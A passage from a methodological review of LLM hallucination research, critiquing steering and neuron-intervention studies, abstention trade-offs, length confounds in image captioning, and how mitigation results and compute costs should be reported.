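The results don't show why steering failed. Roy and colleagues don't report how often steering changed an answer at all, and they didn't try a random direction or a vector already known to affect the model. The steering may have been too weak or badly placed, or the models may never have learned the answers. Pythia-160M answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, so it probably hadn't learned most of the facts, and steering can't supply them.

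Strengthening the signal instead of weakening it would avoid the problem of missing facts, because a model doesn't need extra knowledge to get a question wrong. If the signal causes hallucination, strengthening it should turn some correct answers into wrong ones. Roy and colleagues steered in both directions but counted only corrections.

### Does the model know the answer?

*HACK* directly tested whether knowledge limits steering. The researchers collected six answers to each question from a model. They treated the model as knowing the answer if all six were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. They then looked for known questions that the model got wrong under a different prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. Models got 4% to 14% of known questions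 wrong under a different prompt, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, a steering method that pushes activations towards a "truthful" direction, to improve answers on TruthfulQA. According to Roy and colleagues, much of the work since then has assumed that a direction found by a probe will also control the model. *HACK* used the 2023 method's way of choosing where to intervene. It steered the 48 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose activations best separated hallucinated from correct answers.

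The table shows the share of wrong answers that steering corrected on held-out TriviaQA questions. Each range covers four kinds of prompt.

| Model | Model doesn't know the answer | Model knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.7–6.6% | 18.1–21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7–7.5% | 13.4–16.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 6.2–7.4% | 13.6–18.5% |

Steering corrected about two to four times as large a share of errors when the model knew the answer as when it didn't, and the gap appeared in every model and prompt setting. This is good evidence that steering can recover knowledge a model has but fails to use. It also means a zero correction rate is hard to interpret unless researchers know how many of the wrong answers the model could have got right.

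The experiment is less informative about the direction itself. For the known questions, changing the prompt was enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a random disturbance might turn some of them back. The results table has no comparison with random vectors to show how many. The researchers also built a separate vector for each kind of error, so part of the gap could come from one vector being better than the other. Even where the model knew the answer, steering left about 80% or more of the errors uncorrected.

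These results make missing knowledge a less convincing explanation for why Roy and colleagues' steering corrected none of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. At a correction rate of 5%, about the lowest in the table, it would have corrected around nine. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompts, but it suggests that a problem with the intervention, such as its single layer and position, was at least partly responsible.

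### Selected neurons and random neurons

*Readable but Not Controllable* includes the random comparison that Roy and colleagues left out. The researchers chose neurons and directions using 80% of each model's answers and tested interventions on the other 20%. They intervened on the neurons that contribute most to their layer's output, the main axis of variation in the activations, and the difference between average activations for hallucinated and correct answers. For comparison, they steered random neurons and unrelated directions, and ran the procedure at zero strength.

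The effect on the model's output, summarised as a "swing", was 0.012 for the selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones, a difference of +0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, no comparison between targeted steering and the controls was significant after correction for multiple tests.

The interval only just includes zero and is mostly positive, so it does not show that selected and random neurons have the same effect. But if the swing is a change in the share of correct answers, then by this interval selected neurons moved that share by at most about one percentage point more than random neurons did. That is too little to be useful for controlling hallucination.

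Random neurons may also be a poor control. The same paper found that a few hundred random neurons carry almost all of the detection signal. If the researchers steered sets of that size, both interventions changed the signal, and we would expect similar results even if the signal did cause errors. The comparison with unrelated directions avoids this problem, so reporting its estimate and interval alongside those for the neurons would be helpful.

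The researchers argue that their interventions were not too weak, because correctness stayed flat as they increased the strength. But correctness would also stay flat if every strength they tried was too low. A better check would be to raise the strength until the text begins to break down, or to run a positive control, such as a vector known to change refusals.

Several of the 16 comparisons had little chance of detecting an effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hallucinated on only 89 questions from the automatically generated part of PubMedQA, so the test split contains about 18 hallucinated answers. Even if steering broke no correct answers and the control changed nothing, steering would have to fix at least 10 of the 18 for the result to be significant under an exact test corrected for 16 comparisons. PMC-LLaMA has about 1,500 hallucinated answers in the MedQA test split, so under the same assumptions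 fixing 10, or less than 1%, would be enough.

The paper acknowledges this problem for the automatic part of PubMedQA, where it says several test splits have fewer than 50 hallucinated answers. By the paper's counts, three of the four models have fewer than 50 there, and Llama-3.1 has about 41 on the expert-labelled part. The remaining 12 comparisons are better evidence and deserve more weight than the total of 16.

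### Refusals and corrections

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports a convincing intervention, but on a behaviour unrelated to hallucination. When asked for JSON, a data format, Gemma 2-2B-it always wrapped its output in code-block markers. Adding one vector to the activations removed the markers on every test query, while none of 100 random vectors of the same size had any effect. This result easily passes the first two tests and shows that the researchers' steering procedure can change the model's behaviour.

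For hallucination, the researchers compared a direction that detects invented entities with one that makes the model refuse to answer. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.12 for Gemma 2-2B-it, an angle of about 83 degrees, and between 0.12 and 0.20 for all four models tested. They treat this small positive value as a consistent property of language models.

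A simpler explanation may be that the two directions are built from overlapping word lists. The detection direction is the average output vector for five cautious opening words, such as "I" and "Unfortunately", minus the average for five confident ones. The refusal direction uses four words on each side. "I" is on the positive side of both, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long, each shared word would add or subtract 1/20 from the dot product, leaving a net 1/20. Dividing by the lengths of the two directions (√0.4 and √0.5) gives a cosine of 0.11, so the overlap could account for most of the 0.12. Using the same lists on every model would then give similar values each time.

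The broader finding doesn't depend on that number. The researchers also built a detection direction from the model's activations, without any word lists. It detected invented entities perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and steering along it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

They then rotated the detection direction based on word lists by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested it on 115 new questions:

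| Questions | Number | Outcome | No steering | Rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 30 | Refused | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible invented facts | 30 | Refused | 13% | 60% |
| Easy real facts | 25 | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure real facts | 20 | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| Real names that sound invented | 10 | Correct | 60% | 60% |

The effect holds on new questions, and it is selective, because the same vector produced many more refusals on invented entities but hardly any on real ones. The abstract reports 1.8% false refusals next to a sample size of 115, but that rate comes from one refusal among the 55 questions about real entities. With so few questions, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

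The experiment doesn't show that the rotation helped. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated detection direction and 18 with the rotated one. A difference of one answer is no evidence that either direction works better. The larger test compared the rotated direction only with no steering, so the unrotated direction or a random one might have done about as well. The unrotated direction also cut invented answers from about 70% to 40% on another set of 100 fake entities, which is more control than the paper's title suggests.

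The successes in this study are refusals. Refusing is the right response to a question about a country that doesn't exist, because the question has no correct answer, but most factual errors concern real things. On real names that sound invented, the model got 6 out of 10 right both with and without steering. The study therefore supports a claim about declining to answer questions on invented entities, but gives no reason to expect that the same vector would correct an ordinary factual error.

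The effect may not carry over to larger models either. The researchers had to use a different intervention strength for each small model, and Gemma 2-9B-it was resistant to the intervention.

### Neurons that affect compliance

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They trained a classifier with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, which left fewer than 0.1% of each model's neurons. On TriviaQA, a classifier using these neurons was right 76.9% of the time for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 62.0% for one using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

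They then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured four kinds of behaviour: answering questions with false premises, accepting misleading passages, giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, and following harmful instructions. All four generally became more common as the factor increased. Each increase of 1 in the factor raised the rate by an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

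This is positive causal evidence, and the largest models are much bigger than those in any other study in this section. But it shows that the neurons affect compliance with the user, and Gao and colleagues describe them as part of a general tendency to comply even at the expense of truth. Helping with a harmful request isn't a hallucination, so an intervention that changes that behavior fails the specificity test.

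Two of the four tests are closer to hallucination. Accepting a false premise often leads a model to invent details, as when it answers a question about cats' feathers. The result of the test with misleading passages depends on how hallucination is defined. That test uses FaithEval, a benchmark that gives a model credit for following the passage even when it contradicts well-known facts. Amplifying these neurons makes the model hallucinate less on FaithEval if hallucination means departing from the source, but more if it means saying something false.

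In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B with stricter labels and found nine neurons out of 348,160. If these neurons cause hallucination, switching them off should raise factual accuracy on TriviaQA, but accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large.

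Cavus and colleagues say this confirms the original causal claim, because the drop is statistically significant and switching off random neurons didn't reproduce it. However, their significance test compares switching the neurons off with leaving them alone, not with switching off random neurons. In their second model, MedGemma 4B, accuracy on biomedical questions fell both when they switched the neurons off and when they doubled the neurons' activation, which looks more like general disruption than control of hallucination.

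The result doesn't refute Gao and colleagues either. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, while Gao and colleagues intervened only on those with positive weights, which are more active during hallucinations. The larger set may include neurons that help the model answer correctly. The accuracy measure also counts refusals as wrong. Switching the neurons off might make the model less compliant and so more likely to refuse questions, which would lower its accuracy even if it gave no more false answers. Separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals would show whether refusals explain the drop.

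The follow-up offers better evidence on whether these particular neurons are special. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B had activations that correlated above 0.7 with those of a neuron outside the set. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only partly. No neuron was selected for all three datasets. A different sample could easily have produced a different list of "hallucination neurons", so a paper that reports such a list shouldn't claim to have located hallucination.

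### Entity recognition and natural errors

Ferrando and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that represent whether it recognises the person or thing in a question. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into components that are easier to interpret. Cavus and colleagues report that these directions, found in base models, also affected the behaviour of the chat versions. Gao and colleagues cite this work and a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic as case studies linking hallucinations to specific activations.

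This approach is promising because it offers a mechanism. A model that doesn't recognise a name ought to decline to answer, so a fault in recognition could explain why it invents an answer instead. Case studies can trace how this happens for particular questions. To learn how many of a model's hallucinations the mechanism explains, researchers would also have to measure it over a representative set of ordinary errors.

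A feature that distinguishes invented entities from real ones may not be useful for controlling the model's behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, one sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2-2B-it was active for 88% of invented entities and no real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not increase refusals, and the model gave two fewer correct answers about real entities. The feature was in layer 22 of 26, so it may reflect an outcome already determined in earlier layers.

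None of the steering experiments in this section shows what share of a model's ordinary hallucinations a signal accounts for. *HACK* comes closest, since it reports the share of errors that steering corrected, but its researchers searched for prompts that would produce errors on questions the model could answer. Gao and colleagues amplified neurons to as much as three times their usual activation, and an effect at that level doesn't show that the neurons matter at their usual activation. The researchers suggest that amplification may push the model's activations outside their normal range, which would explain why compliance sometimes fell at intermediate strengths.

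To test whether an internal signal causes hallucination, researchers could collect hallucinations from normal use of the model and check whether the signal is stronger on them than on correct answers to similar questions. They could then return the signal to the level typical of correct answers and count how many errors disappear. They should count only errors on questions the model can answer in other conditions, and report the rest separately.

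### How to word positive and null results

The wording of a positive result should go no further than the evidence:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe works on held-out answers | "Information about errors can be read from this layer." |
| An intervention changes answers | "Adding this vector at these settings changed the hallucination rate from X to Y." |
| The change exceeds that from random interventions | "The effect depends on this direction and not only on the size of the disturbance." |
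| Refusals, agreement and text quality change little | "The intervention affects hallucination specifically, among the behaviours we measured." |
| The effect appears on new data | "The effect holds on these datasets and models." |
| Restoring normal levels removes natural errors | "This signal contributes to about X% of the model's hallucinations on these questions." |

A study can pass a later test without passing an earlier one. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* used new questions in its main steering test but had no random comparison. Its result supports the claim that the vector increased refusals on new questions about invented entities, but not that the direction is responsible for refusals. Authors should also name the behaviour they measured. For example, *H-Neurons* can accurately report that the neurons affect compliance, but not that they cause hallucination.

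Null results need the same care. What authors can say depends mainly on whether the intervention could have worked and how precisely they measured its effect:

| Null result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| No sign that the procedure can change the model's behaviour | "The experiment doesn't show whether this signal affects hallucination." |
| The procedure works on another behaviour, but the interval is wide | "We found no effect, but can't rule out a change of up to X points." |
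| The procedure works on another behaviour, and the interval is narrow | "Any effect of this intervention is probably smaller than X points." |
| The same narrow result across many layers, positions and directions | "None of the interventions we tried had an effect larger than X points." |

Even the last of these doesn't support the claim that the signal plays no causal role. Many directions can carry the same information, as the two nearly perpendicular detectors in Gemma show, and the model may use one that nobody tried. If the signal is non-linear, every linear intervention could also miss it.

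In their summary, Roy and colleagues could make the narrower claim that adding the probe's direction at one layer and one position corrected none of about 180 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B. For *Readable but Not Controllable*, the claim that selected neurons had at most a slightly larger effect than random neurons fits the evidence better than the title does.

For readers to interpret a null result, authors should report:

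- how they built the direction, and the layers, positions and strengths they tried
- how many answers changed in any way, including from one wrong answer to another
- the strength at which the text began to break down
- the result of a positive control using the same procedure
- the result for random interventions of equal size, with an interval for the difference
- how many of the hallucinated answers were to questions the model can answer correctly under other conditions
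- whether steering in the opposite direction made correct answers wrong
- the smallest effect the experiment had a good chance of detecting

Authors should choose the smallest effect that would matter before running the experiment. Otherwise, a study with 18 hallucinated answers and one with 1,500 can both end in "no significant effect", even though only the larger one could have detected a modest improvement.

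## When has an intervention reduced hallucination?

A model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong. After its developers train it to hallucinate less, it gets 550 of the same questions right, gets 150 wrong, and declines to answer 300.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 550 |
| Wrong | 300 | 150 |
| Declined | 0 | 300 |
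| Accuracy on all questions | 70% | 55% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 70% | 78.6% |

The developers could announce that they had halved hallucinations, and a critic could reply that the model now answers 150 fewer questions correctly. Both would be right, because the two scores treat declined questions differently. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy on all questions counts a declined question as wrong, while a hallucination rate over all questions counts it as right.

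Neither score shows whether the model has become better at anything. If the original model had withheld 300 answers at random, it would have given 490 right answers and 210 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would have fallen from 30% to 21%.

Abstention also distorts comparisons between models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. They abstained on about 31% and 3%, respectively. The paper takes the equal accuracy to mean that the models have equal knowledge, but Llama may have been able to answer some of the questions it abstained on. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Bang and colleagues. On one task, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but it refused 56.77% of the questions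 it should have answered.

### Comparing models at the same abstention rate

A fairer test lets the original model decline as often as the trained one. Researchers withhold the 300 answers with the original model's lowest confidence scores and count the right and wrong answers that remain. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.71 would leave about 550 right and 150 wrong, so the training would have achieved nothing that a confidence threshold could not. An AUROC of 0.79 would leave about 576 right and 124 wrong, which is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the trained model gave.

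Even at a matched abstention rate, the totals don't show how the model improved. These two hypothetical interventions both end with 550 right, 150 wrong and 300 declined:

| Change | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers now declined | 150 | 210 |
| Wrong answers now declined | 150 | 90 |
| Wrong answers now right | 0 | 60 |

Intervention A corrects no errors, but it chooses fairly well which answers to withhold. Intervention B corrects 60 errors, but it chooses which answers to withhold no better than random, since 30% of the answers it withholds were wrong, the same share as in the whole set. Keeping B's corrections and replacing its rule for withholding answers could give a better result.

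Zhang and colleagues express this as a formula for risk, the share of attempted questions that a model gets wrong:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original error rate and c is coverage, the share of questions attempted. G_ans is the number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of questions attempted. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. Both interventions have a risk of 21.4%, which is 0.429 − 0 − 0.429 × 0.5 for A and 0.429 − 0.086 − 0.429 × 0.3 for B.

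They applied the formula to TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining. They compared it with the same starting models without this training, withholding those models' least confident answers until coverage matched. Across three open-weight models and three sets of factual questions, 84.29% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the starting model got wrong. Thresholding on token probabilities gave 59.47%, and on semantic entropy 84.64%. TruthRL was therefore on average no better than the best threshold at choosing what to decline. Its remaining advantage came from answering better, with an average G_ans of 5.07%.

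This suggests training a model only for accuracy and leaving abstention to a separate threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried that, using a probe to score confidence, and their average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at matched coverage. The lead is not very secure, because they won 17 of 27 comparisons and a fair coin would do at least that well about one time in eight. Their method also lets an operator move the threshold later, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when they retrained it with different rewards for declining to answer.

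*Do I Really Know?* (2026) also recommends counting the questions that the original model answered correctly but the changed model refuses. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports about seven useful abstentions for each one that withheld a correct answer. Readers need the original error rate to interpret that ratio, because if the original model got 87.5% of the questions wrong, declining at random would also give seven to one.

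### The utility-error curve

A comparison at one abstention rate shows only one point on the utility-error curve, and Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve. Researchers do this by moving the confidence threshold from its loosest setting to its strictest and, at each step, plotting the share of all questions answered correctly (utility) against the share answered wrongly (error).

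Yona and colleagues illustrate the curve with 25,000 simulated answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions with an AUROC of 0.71. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration could not explain the losses. The values below follow from the two distributions.

| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Right answers discarded | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
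|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 22% |
| 12.5% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 54% | 13% |
| 1% | 85% | 8% |

At an error rate of 5%, the paper's own simulation gives the 52% loss mentioned earlier instead of 54%. A better detector, with an AUROC of 0.85, would reduce the loss to about 28%.

The least confident answers are mostly wrong, so abstaining on them removes the first few errors while losing few correct answers. Each further cut in errors loses more correct answers. A paper that reports only the cut from 25% to 20% would make it look as if abstention loses almost no correct answers.

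The last column matters because Yona and colleagues count errors over all questions. A user who hears that a system has a 5% error rate will probably assume that 5% of its answers are wrong, but at that setting about 13% are. Reducing that share to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers. The 97% figure depends heavily on how many errors receive the very highest scores, which the simulation assumes rather than measures, but the example shows why every error rate needs a stated denominator.

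Yona and colleagues make three recommendations for mitigation studies. Researchers should:

- plot the full curve, because a single AUROC or calibration score hides the cost of reaching a particular error rate
- show that the method gives more right answers than the baseline at a fixed error rate
- test the changed model on other tasks, including easy questions, reasoning, coding and creative work

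The second recommendation distinguishes an improved model from a more cautious one. A better method gives users more right answers for the same number of wrong ones, while raising the refusal threshold only moves the model along its existing tradeoff between right and wrong answers.

### Could better detectors remove the trade-off?

Yona and colleagues discuss the objection that they treat a temporary weakness of detectors as a permanent limit. Language models may already represent whether a statement is true. If they do, a better probe could separate right answers from wrong ones, and models could abstain without withholding many right answers.

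They reply that this would require a representation of truth that works for the whole range of rare facts, and they doubt that one exists, partly because truthfulness probes generalise poorly. They say that on knowledge-intensive tasks, no published method comes near an AUROC of 0.95, where the loss would become negligible. They would rather have models express uncertainty, giving the user a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it.

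The objection has some merit. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, changing the confidence score was enough to raise the share of declined answers that were wrong from 59% to 85%, so much of the apparent loss of correct answers from abstention can be due to a poor detector. Detectors also don't have to be universal, since a hospital could use one that works only on the questions its staff ask. But most of the medical probes described earlier did much worse on medical datasets they weren't trained on, so a detector that works on one set of medical questions may not work well on another. The loss from abstention is best measured for each detector and set of questions, with the simulated 52% treated as an illustration.

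### Fewer hallucinated objects in shorter captions

When a task calls for longer outputs, a model can also reduce errors by writing less. The problem is easy to see in image captioning because researchers can check each object in a caption against a list of what the image contains. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), one model's hallucination rate was about ten times as high in long captions as in short ones.

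In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) tried to reduce object hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight vision-language model. They ranked its 1,024 attention heads by how much less each attended to the image around hallucinated object words than around correct ones. They then switched off the top-ranked heads one at a time and selected the 32 that most affected the probability of hallucinated words.

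They used these heads in two ways. They trained a small adapter that changed only the selected heads, with human-written captions as good examples and the model's own hallucinated captions as bad ones. They also added a "grounding" rule that makes object words less likely whenever the heads pay little attention to the image. These are the results on 400 new images:

| | Captions with a hallucinated object | Object mentions that are hallucinated | Average words |
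|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Grounding only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

With both changes, the share of captions containing a hallucinated object fell by 14 percentage points, but captions were half as long. Recall, the share of objects in the image that the captions mentioned, fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Sandhu and colleagues report these losses prominently and attribute the shorter captions partly to the training examples, because the human-written captions among them were short.

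Shorter captions alone could explain a change this large. If the original model's risk of hallucinating were the same at every word, stopping its captions at 29.6 words would leave a hallucinated object in about 20% of them, compared with 23.0% with the intervention.

Sandhu and colleagues tested whether the combined method reduced hallucination only by writing shorter captions. They gave every method the same maximum length. At limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens, the original model hallucinated in 28.0%, 36.5% and 51.2% of captions, and the combined method in 21.5%, 23.0% and 21.5%. They argue that writing less therefore can't explain the whole reduction.

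Setting the same maximum length for both methods does not control for caption length, because the captions can still differ in length. With a 64-token limit, the original model's captions averaged 49.5 words and the combined method's averaged 27.9. The gap between the methods also grows with the limit, but it would also grow if caption length explained it, since a higher limit lets the original model write much more.

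The captions closest in length are those from the combined method with a 128-token limit (43.7 words on average) and the original model with a 64-token limit (49.5 words). The method hallucinated in 21.5% of captions and the original model in 28.0%. Lowering the limit from 80 to 64 tokens shortened the original model's captions by 11 words and reduced its rate by 8.5 points. If that trend continued down to 43.7 words, most of the method's benefit would disappear, because the original model would hallucinate in about 24% of captions and about 9.0% of its object mentions would be hallucinated, compared with 9.2% for the method. This is an extrapolation, but researchers could check it without generating new captions by cutting each original caption to the length of the method's caption for the same image and rescoring both for hallucinations and recall.

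The grounding rule provides better evidence because, on its own, it lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object by 6 points (p = 0.03) while caption length stayed about the same. But the drop was only 1 to 2 points at the 64-token and 128-token limits, and the fall in hallucinated object mentions was not significant.

In the token-limit results, the combined method's hallucination rate fell from 23.0% at 80 tokens to 21.5% at 128, and the adapter's fell from 26.5% to 22.25%. If a model always picks the most probable token, as the original model did, a higher limit can only add text, not remove hallucinated objects. Something besides the limit probably differed between these runs.

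In another control, on 200 separate images, an adapter for randomly chosen heads left 40% of captions with a hallucinated object, about the same as the original model, while the adapter for the selected heads left 10%. The effect therefore depends on which heads are adapted. However, the main text gives no caption lengths for this test, so the selected heads might control how much the model writes more than how well it describes the image.

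Some studies adjust for length by counting hallucinated objects per 100 tokens. The method in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lowered this rate and also shortened captions. The adjustment helps but doesn't fully correct for length. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that hallucinated objects become more common later in a caption, so cutting off the end also lowers the rate per token. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) instead compares methods at equal F1, which here combines the accuracy of object mentions with recall. In that comparison, its method cut the share of Qwen2-VL's captions with a hallucinated object from 30.0% to 21.0%. This is stronger evidence of a real improvement because a method that avoids errors by leaving objects out would lose recall.

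### Which errors did the method correct?

An intervention that corrects errors may correct only one kind. Kim and colleagues sort wrong answers by asking the same question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and decoding settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if any of these attempts produces the right answer. If none does, they label the error expressed uncertainty if the model expresses uncertainty in at least one attempt, and a confabulation otherwise.

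They tested 14 published methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For the seven that rely on uncertainty, they report how often the methods missed each type of error and what share of the detected errors they corrected. Applied to 1,000 wrong answers with the mix of types in the study, those averages give roughly the following:

| Type of error | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
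| Semantic illusion | 620 | 399 | 118 |
| Confabulation | 360 | 237 | 9 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 651 | 127 |

These methods corrected about 20% of the errors they detected, but the rate was 29.5% for semantic illusions and 3.9% for confabulations. Reporting only the average would hide this difference. The average also depends on the mix of errors, so the same methods would look worse on a benchmark with rarer facts, where more errors are likely to be confabulations. Correction rates for confabulations varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%, and even they did better on semantic illusions.

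One objection is that the gap follows from the definitions, since a confabulation is defined as an error that rewording can't fix. Kim and colleagues answer that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. This only partly answers the objection, because rewording alone would also produce a gap. For the typical semantic illusion, 13% to 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer, so asking once more in different words would correct some of these errors but no confabulations. The study needs this baseline to show how much the methods add. *HACK* found a similar gap with steering, which corrected more errors when the model knew the answer.

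The results for expressed uncertainty are harder to interpret. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors labelled as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share labelled as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The answers to the original questions had not changed, so for most of the relabelled errors, a user would still have seen a confident wrong answer. This weakens the paper's claim that detectors mainly flag expressed uncertainty, which it does not count as hallucination, because in many of these cases the detector correctly flagged the answer.

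The labels are still useful for breaking down a result. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases per question gave labels close to those from all 30. Authors who use the labels should report how many paraphrases they tried, because trying more can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but not the reverse.

### Side effects on other tasks

Making a model more careful about facts may affect its work on tasks where facts are not the main concern. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested two mitigation methods, Chain of Verification and DoLa, on programming problems and story writing, and a third, retrieval, on programming problems only. They used open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Chain of Verification has a model draft an answer, write and answer questions that check the draft, and then revise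 it. DoLa changes how the model chooses each token by subtracting an early layer's predictions from a later layer's.

Chain of Verification, DoLa and retrieval were all expected to reduce creativity, but their effects differed. Chain of Verification mostly increased the variety of the output, by 2% to 8% on stories and by up to 12.5% on programming problems for the smallest model. DoLa mostly reduced variety, usually by less than 3%, although the smallest model lost about 8% on stories. The effect of retrieval ranged from −5% to +3%, depending on the model. None of the methods had much effect on whether the output met the task's requirements.

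Most of these changes are small, and each is an average of only three runs, so the direction is more believable than the size. For stories, variety is the share of word sequences that are not repeats, which tends to rise as a text gets shorter, so a method that shortened the stories could appear to make them more creative. For programming, the score is higher for programs that use techniques missing from human solutions, whether or not the programs work. Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity but not hallucination on these tasks, so their results can't show how much creativity is lost for a given reduction in hallucination.

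### What to report about mitigation

A paper should report the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers before and after the intervention, and how many answers moved between these groups. For the invented example, a clear summary would read: "On the same 1,000 questions, right answers fell from 700 to 550, wrong answers fell from 300 to 150, and the model declined 300. When the original model withheld its 300 least confident answers, it gave 576 right and 124 wrong." The intervention therefore did worse than a confidence threshold that withheld the same number of answers.

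Papers should report absolute changes alongside relative ones. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 15% and cutting it from 2% to 1% are both 50% reductions, but the first removes 150 errors per 1,000 questions and the second removes 10.

As with detectors, statistical tests should be paired. Sandhu and colleagues used a paired test and found a difference of 14 points, with a 95% interval of 9 to 19. The interval's width implies that roughly 84 of the 400 captions lost all their hallucinated objects and roughly 28 that previously had none gained one. Authors should publish these counts directly, because an intervention that fixes 84 outputs and damages 28 is riskier than one that fixes 56 and damages none, although the net change is the same.

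If an intervention has several parts, authors should test each separately, as Sandhu and colleagues did with the adapter and the grounding rule. Training studies also need a control with the same amount of extra training but without the component under test. One control in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* gave extra weight to the questions the model was unsure about without teaching it to abstain. Hallucination stayed at its original level, so the extra practice did not explain the improvement.

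The baseline should match the intervention in abstention rate for short answers and in actual average length, not just in token limit, for longer ones. Authors who can vary the threshold should publish the whole utility-error curve, with intervals and a stated denominator for the error rate. The baseline should also have comparable computing resources, since methods such as semantic entropy require several answers to each question.

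Finally, researchers should run the changed model on tasks the intervention was not meant to affect, including easy factual questions the model answered before the change. These tests need enough items to reveal a loss that would matter. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 80%, an unpaired comparison has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a paper could report "no significant loss" when the loss is serious.

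## How should compute overhead be reported?

Withholding answers with low token probabilities adds almost no computation, because the model computes those probabilities anyway. Semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers to every question. If a paper compares the two methods only on accuracy, readers can't tell whether semantic entropy is worth the extra computation. They also need to know its overhead, which is the computation, time or money it takes beyond producing the ordinary answer.

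### The parts of overhead

Some compute is needed for every answer, while one-time compute becomes negligible per answer with enough use. In the table, an entailment model is a small classifier that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another.

| Part | Methods that need it | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Extra generations | Those that compare several answers | Every answer checked |
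| Judge or entailment calls | Those that use a second model to compare or grade texts | Every answer checked |
| Activation extraction | Probes | Every answer checked |
| Retrieval | Those that consult documents | Every answer, plus building the index once |
| Probe training | Supervised probes | Once per model |
| Labelling | Supervised probes | Once per model and kind of question |

Labelling is easy to overlook because it takes human time rather than compute. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that two probes came close to their best accuracy on TruthfulQA with about 250 labelled answers. If each label takes two minutes and annotators earn $30 an hour, 250 labels cost $250. That is 25 cents per answer for a service that checks 1,000 answers and 0.025 cents for one that checks a million. An operator who would otherwise spend one cent per answer on extra samples recovers the $250 after 25,000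 answers. But probes often transfer badly, so the operator may have to pay for new labels when users ask different kinds of questions.

### Why measures of cost disagree

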